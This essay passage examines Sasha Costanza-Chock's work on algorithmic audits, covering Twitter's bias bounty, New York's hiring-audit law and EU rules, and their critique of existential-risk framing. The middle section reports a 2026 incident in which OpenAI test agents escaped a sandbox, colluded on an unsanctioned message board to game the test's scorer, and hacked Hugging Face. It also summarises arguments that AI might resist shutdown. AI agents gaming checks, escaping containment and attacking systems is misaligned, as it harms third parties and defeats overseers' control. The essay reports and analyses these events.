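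Twitter ran the first public trial in 2021. Users had complained in October 2020 after finding that its photo-cropping software favoured white faces over Black ones. According to Twitter (2021), its assessment confirmed that the model did not treat everyone fairly, and in May 2021 it began showing standard photos uncropped in its mobile app. It then released the code and invited outsiders to look for harms its staff had missed. Tech Brew (2021) reported that the contest opened on 30 July and paid $7,000 in prizes.

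Twitter announced the winners about ten days later. They had found biases against elderly people, disabled people and Arabic text, according to The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021). The first-prize winner cautioned that technology often does harm because of how people designed it, not because of a mistake that someone could report and fix.

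That is a good return for $7,000, and it supports the idea that outsiders notice things a company's staff overlook. But Twitter had started to phase out the cropping before the contest opened, so the trial couldn't show whether a bounty would persuade a company to change a product it wanted to keep. Ordinary users had also found the original problem without being paid. Some people interested in bounties continued with a project called Bias Buccaneers. The OECD OPSI collection of innovation case studies lists Microsoft and Twitter among the companies involved in the project's first bounty.

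### New York City's test of mandatory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a test of several of the audit study's recommendations, although it passed in 2021, before the study appeared. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion in the city have had to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The employer hires the auditor, so this is a second-party audit by Costanza-Chock and colleagues' definition, although they called it a third-party one.

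The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

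In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, reports that the students found 18 audits and 13 notices. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit might therefore be breaking the law, might use no such tool, or might have concluded that its tool falls outside the definition. Nobody outside the company can tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

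The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market would fail that test. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad ratio, since it could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

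The law requires results for combinations of race and sex, as Costanza-Chock would want. But auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they omitted about a fifth of the impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Black women faced the same problem of small numbers in court.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected all the audits they could find, 116 of them published by November 2024, and judged them inadequate as tests of bias. One problem was that employers didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the example above another 50 women applied without stating their sex, and the tool advanced five of them. The true selection rate for women would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide such violations of the four-fifths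 rule. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city left auditors to work out how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city agency responsible for the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the agency. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The agency has since gained money, staff and a data analysis division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm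 advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

### Europe and general-purpose models

The EU gives outsiders a larger role. Under its Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess the risks they pose to society and submit to independent audits, and researchers approved by regulators can request data from them. This could partly solve the access problem that third-party auditors described. But Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warn that traditional auditing firms may dominate the required audits and reduce them to standard procedures.

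Under a separate law, the AI Act, providers must show that high-risk systems meet its requirements, and an outside body must check the documentation for some of these systems. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues for adding audits by researchers and civil society groups. The EU has since delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to a July 2026 report in the National Law Review. There is therefore no record of compliance to compare with New York's.

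General-purpose models make reporting harder, because one flaw can affect many products and the models of several companies. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, proposes addressing this with a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who investigate in good faith, and a shared system for sending each report to every developer it concerns. The proposal extends the League's earlier ideas about bounties and incident reports to models that have no single community of users.

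### Whether audits lead to change

Some researchers object that audits produce information, which alone does not hold anyone accountable. Birhane, Raji and colleagues reviewed 341 academic papers on AI audits, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others. They concluded that only some audits led to the results the auditors wanted. Outcomes such as a recall, a redesign or a ban were fairly uncommon.

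Amazon dropped its hiring tool after an audit by people who worked for the company. Other companies improved their face-analysis software after *Gender Shades* embarrassed them publicly. The second case fits the 2022 survey, in which 89% of respondents agreed that companies act on ethical problems only under public pressure.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues anticipated the objection and urged regulators to create compliance mechanisms so that audits would lead to real changes. They did not specify who should be able to order a change or how bad a result should have to be to require one. New York's law has no such mechanism for bad results. An employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.5 can publish it, notify applicants and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though someone could still challenge the tool's use under a different law.

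## Why does Costanza-Chock object to the usual account of AI risk?

Costanza-Chock thinks the usual account of AI risk focuses on what machines might do and neglects the companies that build them. They said this in short Bluesky posts in 2026, some of which the site AI Weekly collected, and that year they also took part in a public debate about what social movements should do with AI. They do not appear to have written a long essay on existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The posts offer little argument for their conclusions, so most of the detailed reasoning for and against those conclusions comes from other people.

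### The view they object to

People who worry about existential risk point out that developers train an AI system by rewarding good results rather than writing its goals line by line, and can't yet inspect it well enough to be sure what it will pursue. A system that plans well would have reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire money and computing power, because these help with almost any goal. If it were also better than humans at hacking, persuasion and science, people might be unable to stop it. Engineers usually learn from a failure and try again, but they couldn't do that after permanently losing control of such a system. Those who hold this view therefore think even a modest probability of this happening justifies a lot of work in advance.

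Much of that work concerns technical alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The worry is common among experts. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of computer scientists gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, though about two thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. These figures are personal judgements about something that has never happened, so they are better evidence of how widespread the concern is than of how large the risk is.

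### Aligned AI in a growth economy

Costanza-Chock first argues that AI would still do damage even if technical alignment succeeded completely, because the firms that owned it would be bound to seek growth. For example, a health insurer could use a perfectly aligned model to find every lawful ground for refusing a claim. The model would do what its owner intends, and patients would suffer. Costanza-Chock also wants economic alignment, which means making the incentives and ownership of the firms that build AI serve people and the environment.

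The best reply is that a misaligned system is dangerous no matter who owns it. A workers' cooperative that trained a powerful model with today's methods would be just as unsure of the model's goals as a company is. Economic alignment affects which instructions an AI system receives, but doesn't ensure that it follows them.

O'Neill and colleagues connect the two concerns by arguing that a growth economy itself raises existential risk. They work in post-growth economics, whose supporters want rich countries to stop treating GDP growth as a goal. They say that competition for profit and market dominance gives each AI company a reason to put speed before safety. They also fear that a superintelligent system trained on the idea of endless growth could come to treat people as resources for its own expansion.

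The argument about competition is the stronger one, because a company's aims don't automatically become its model's aims. Developers train language models to predict text and complete tasks, not to raise GDP. But changing who owns the companies might not end the race. Governments owned the nuclear weapons programmes on both sides of the Cold War and raced anyway. O'Neill and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by discussing, as one option, an international research institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

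They also propose that AI should "satisfice" instead of optimising. A satisficing system would try to meet several thresholds at once, such as enough food and housing for everyone within environmental limits, without pushing any single aim to an extreme. This may help less than it seems to, because a system tasked with feeding everyone would still have a reason to stop people switching it off before it finished, and a limited goal doesn't rule out drastic methods. Their other proposals include caps on data centres' energy use and a preference for specialised tools over agents, which are AI systems that act with little human direction. These could reduce the danger even if growth has nothing to do with it, because they limit the systems' power and independence.

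### "Rogue" agents and negligent companies

Costanza-Chock also objects to talk of "rogue" agents, which they think makes a company's negligence look like a display of its power. A firm should be embarrassed when its product breaks into someone else's computers, but describing the product as an AI too clever for its makers also advertises it. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) similarly argue that people who protest against "AI" as if it were a single agent end up reinforcing corporate hype.

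An incident in July 2026 is a good test of the argument. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment it believed was isolated, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning showed that their most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

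OpenAI had not told the agents to do this, so the incident fits the safety researchers' account of a system that pursues something its developers did not intend. The agents were trying to pass a test, so the incident also counts against the idea that only a goal of endless growth makes AI dangerous.

There is also evidence that OpenAI was at fault. It noticed the attack only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI itself says its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. California sued the company in November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of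 agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These incidents make OpenAI look less unusual, but they also make the attack easier to foresee. A company that knows agents behave this way has more reason to prepare for it.

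A company can be at fault for agent behaviour it did not intend. Negligence usually means failing to guard against something nobody wanted. If OpenAI had ordered the attack, people would accuse it of something worse than negligence. Better isolation and monitoring might have prevented the break-in, but the agents would still have been inclined to cheat.

METR and Redwood's investigation can't establish how negligent OpenAI was, because their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. Costanza-Chock could fairly point out that the outside experts studied the agents, while the company's decisions went largely unexamined until state officials began looking into them. But the incident was a poor display of power for OpenAI, because it led to subpoenas and a lawsuit, and the company said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training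 systems.

### What existing law can reach

Costanza-Chock argues that enforcing existing law now helps prevent worse harm later. After the break-in, state officials found laws they could use. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama followed with a subpoena, which its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced in August.

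California's lawsuit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights a community shares. Neither is specific to AI. The state's new law on frontier AI did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

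The fines may be small. California wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted every misled customer, the total could be far larger. California also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and a court order forcing OpenAI to change its practices.

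Existing law also covers harms to individual users. Florida has sued OpenAI for negligence, deceptive practices and public nuisance, among other claims, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports that the complaint alleges the company put speed to market ahead of users' safety.

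These laws work best when officials can identify a company in their jurisdiction, show what it did wrong, and get a ruling before the damage is permanent. They are well suited to misleading safety claims, discriminatory software and repeated failures to contain agents. They are much less useful against a developer abroad or a sudden, irreversible loss of control.

California can use a nuisance claim to address some dangers earlier, by arguing that OpenAI's conduct already puts the public at risk. Non-profit groups have gone further by suing companies including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI for knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*. A ruling in that case could help show how far the courts will go.

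Enforcement now would still help if the worst failures share causes, such as poor monitoring, with the smaller ones that come first. One Project, Costanza-Chock's employer, is sceptical about how much lawsuits can do alone. Its *AI Needs Democratic Governance. Here’s How* argues that recent verdicts against social media companies punished the behaviour but left in place the incentives that caused it. Costanza-Chock's audit research also goes beyond existing law, calling for new duties such as mandatory audits.

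### Whether people will stop thinking for themselves

Costanza-Chock sees a greater danger in people learning to stop thinking for themselves than in rogue machines. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, who has a similar worry, told Nautilus that people won't solve the climate emergency or repair democracy unless they regain confidence in human judgement, and that "everything in the AI world is working against that."

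Neither statement is evidence that this is happening, but researchers could test it. They could randomly assign people to use a chatbot or go without for several months, then ask both groups to solve problems and spot faulty arguments without help, because testing people with the chatbot would measure how well they work with it. Researchers would also need to follow them long enough to tell a lost ability from a lack of recent practice. They could compare a chatbot that answers at once with one that asks users to try first to find out whether companies are teaching people to depend on AI.

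Even a large effect would not show that this danger is greater than extinction, because a later generation could relearn how to think independently, while extinction is permanent. The two dangers may also be connected. People who are used to deferring to AI would be slower to notice a system deceiving them and less willing to overrule it.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

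Many of Costanza-Chock's allies also claim that warnings about extinction draw attention and money away from harm that AI is already doing. Joy Buolamwini made this claim in October 2023. Costanza-Chock does not seem to make it. In their 2018 essay they thought everyday harms were more likely than a sudden leap in machine intelligence, and the 2026 posts also compare dangers, but someone can think one danger is greater without believing that talk about the other distracts from it. Costanza-Chock reposted a WIRED interview with Timnit Gebru, but that doesn't show that they agree with everything in it. They do press the case about present harm. At the 2025 Mozilla Festival they questioned a panel about the use of AI systems in Palestine, according to the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000.

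Müller and Spielkamp give a fuller version of the distraction claim in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They work at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated systems. They accept that long-term risks matter but criticise longtermism, which they describe as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today.

Suppose that a trillion people could live in the future and that a project cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million. On a simple calculation, the project is worth a million lives, far more than a campaign against a biased hiring tool. Müller and Spielkamp object that the probabilities are guesses and that no benefit, however large, can make up for violating someone's rights. They also think risks with complicated causes get too little attention. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy until countries could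 no longer cooperate against a catastrophe.

This is a good argument against some forms of longtermism, but worrying about extinction doesn't require concern for future generations. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction in their own lifetime has enough reason to worry about the eight billion people already alive. Müller and Spielkamp also cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, directed to AI safety research, but the funder might never have spent that money on discrimination or workers' rights.

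The best direct evidence is about public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, then said what worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with. The experiments can't show how years of such headlines affect the priorities of legislators, funders or editors.

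The evidence on officials and funders is mixed. After a wave of extinction warnings in spring 2023, the Biden administration issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million that August, more than twice its 2021 grant. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk were on subjects related to extinction. Nobody knows what officials and funders would have done without the warnings. Extinction talk doesn't seem to distract the public, but its effect on governments' agendas is harder to judge.

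### One Project's alternative

One Project, where Costanza-Chock leads research, has published *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, a programme for democratic control of AI. The programme is the organisation's position, and Costanza-Chock may not agree with every part of it. One Project accepts that technical alignment matters but asks "whose objectives should AI be aligned to?" It answers that the public should control AI's rules, goals, wealth and ownership.

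Citizens' assemblies, chosen by lottery and briefed by experts, would decide which risks are unacceptable. Governments would steer companies towards public goals by buying AI for those purposes or attaching conditions to licences. Part of the wealth from AI would go into a public dividend, and residents would decide how to spend it. The public would also own enough of the largest AI companies to govern them, through bodies independent of the party in power.

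A Global AI Assembly, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would link these institutions. Citizens would set its goals and technical staff would turn them into standards. This part of the programme addresses the race that safety researchers fear, in which a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. A rule that binds all companies removes that disadvantage. One Project thinks the plan could work without China because a few democratic states control the supply chain for advanced chips.

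The precedents are weaker than One Project suggests. It describes the French citizens' convention's climate proposals as binding, but the French government rejected or weakened many of them. Ireland's assemblies made recommendations on marriage equality and abortion, which voters then decided in referendums. These cases show that ordinary people can deliberate well about hard questions, but not that governments or powerful companies would obey an assembly. The IAEA also depends on states to enforce its findings, and it reports serious violations to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

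The dividend may also work against economic alignment. One Project points out that public revenue would increase as AI transformed more of the economy, so citizens who relied on it would have a reason to want AI companies to grow. It cites the Alaska Permanent Fund as proof that people defend such schemes once they have them. But oil revenue pays for that fund, so Alaskans who like the dividend have a reason to support continued drilling.

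### Seize AI or abolish it?

Some of Costanza-Chock's allies think democratic control is the wrong aim because AI can't be reformed. The two sides debated this in April 2026 at Take Back Tech III, a gathering of more than 500 organisers, artists, lawyers and technology workers in Atlanta. According to Feedbagel's *Take Back Tech 2026*, the motion was "Our movements must seize control of AI". MediaJustice, one of the groups behind the event, lists Costanza-Chock among the four speakers for taking back AI to benefit communities. Four others argued for dismantling it. Those for taking AI back gave examples of communities using technology for good, and those for dismantling it traced its origins to white supremacist ideas.

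The debate returned on 5 September at Socialism 2026, a conference in the United States. The conference listed Costanza-Chock, Sarah Hamid, Edith Romero and Tawana Petty as speakers without saying who would take which side. In April, Hamid and Romero had argued for dismantling AI and Petty had moderated, so Costanza-Chock probably argued again for seizing it. That position fits Costanza-Chock's earlier refusal to give up on machine learning, though people sometimes argue for a side in a staged debate without holding that view.

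Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with the technology. Debates like this one partly answer that criticism. But a movement that seized a powerful AI system would still face the technical alignment problem of making the system do what the movement wanted. Abolition would avoid that problem only if it succeeded everywhere, including in countries where the movement has no influence.
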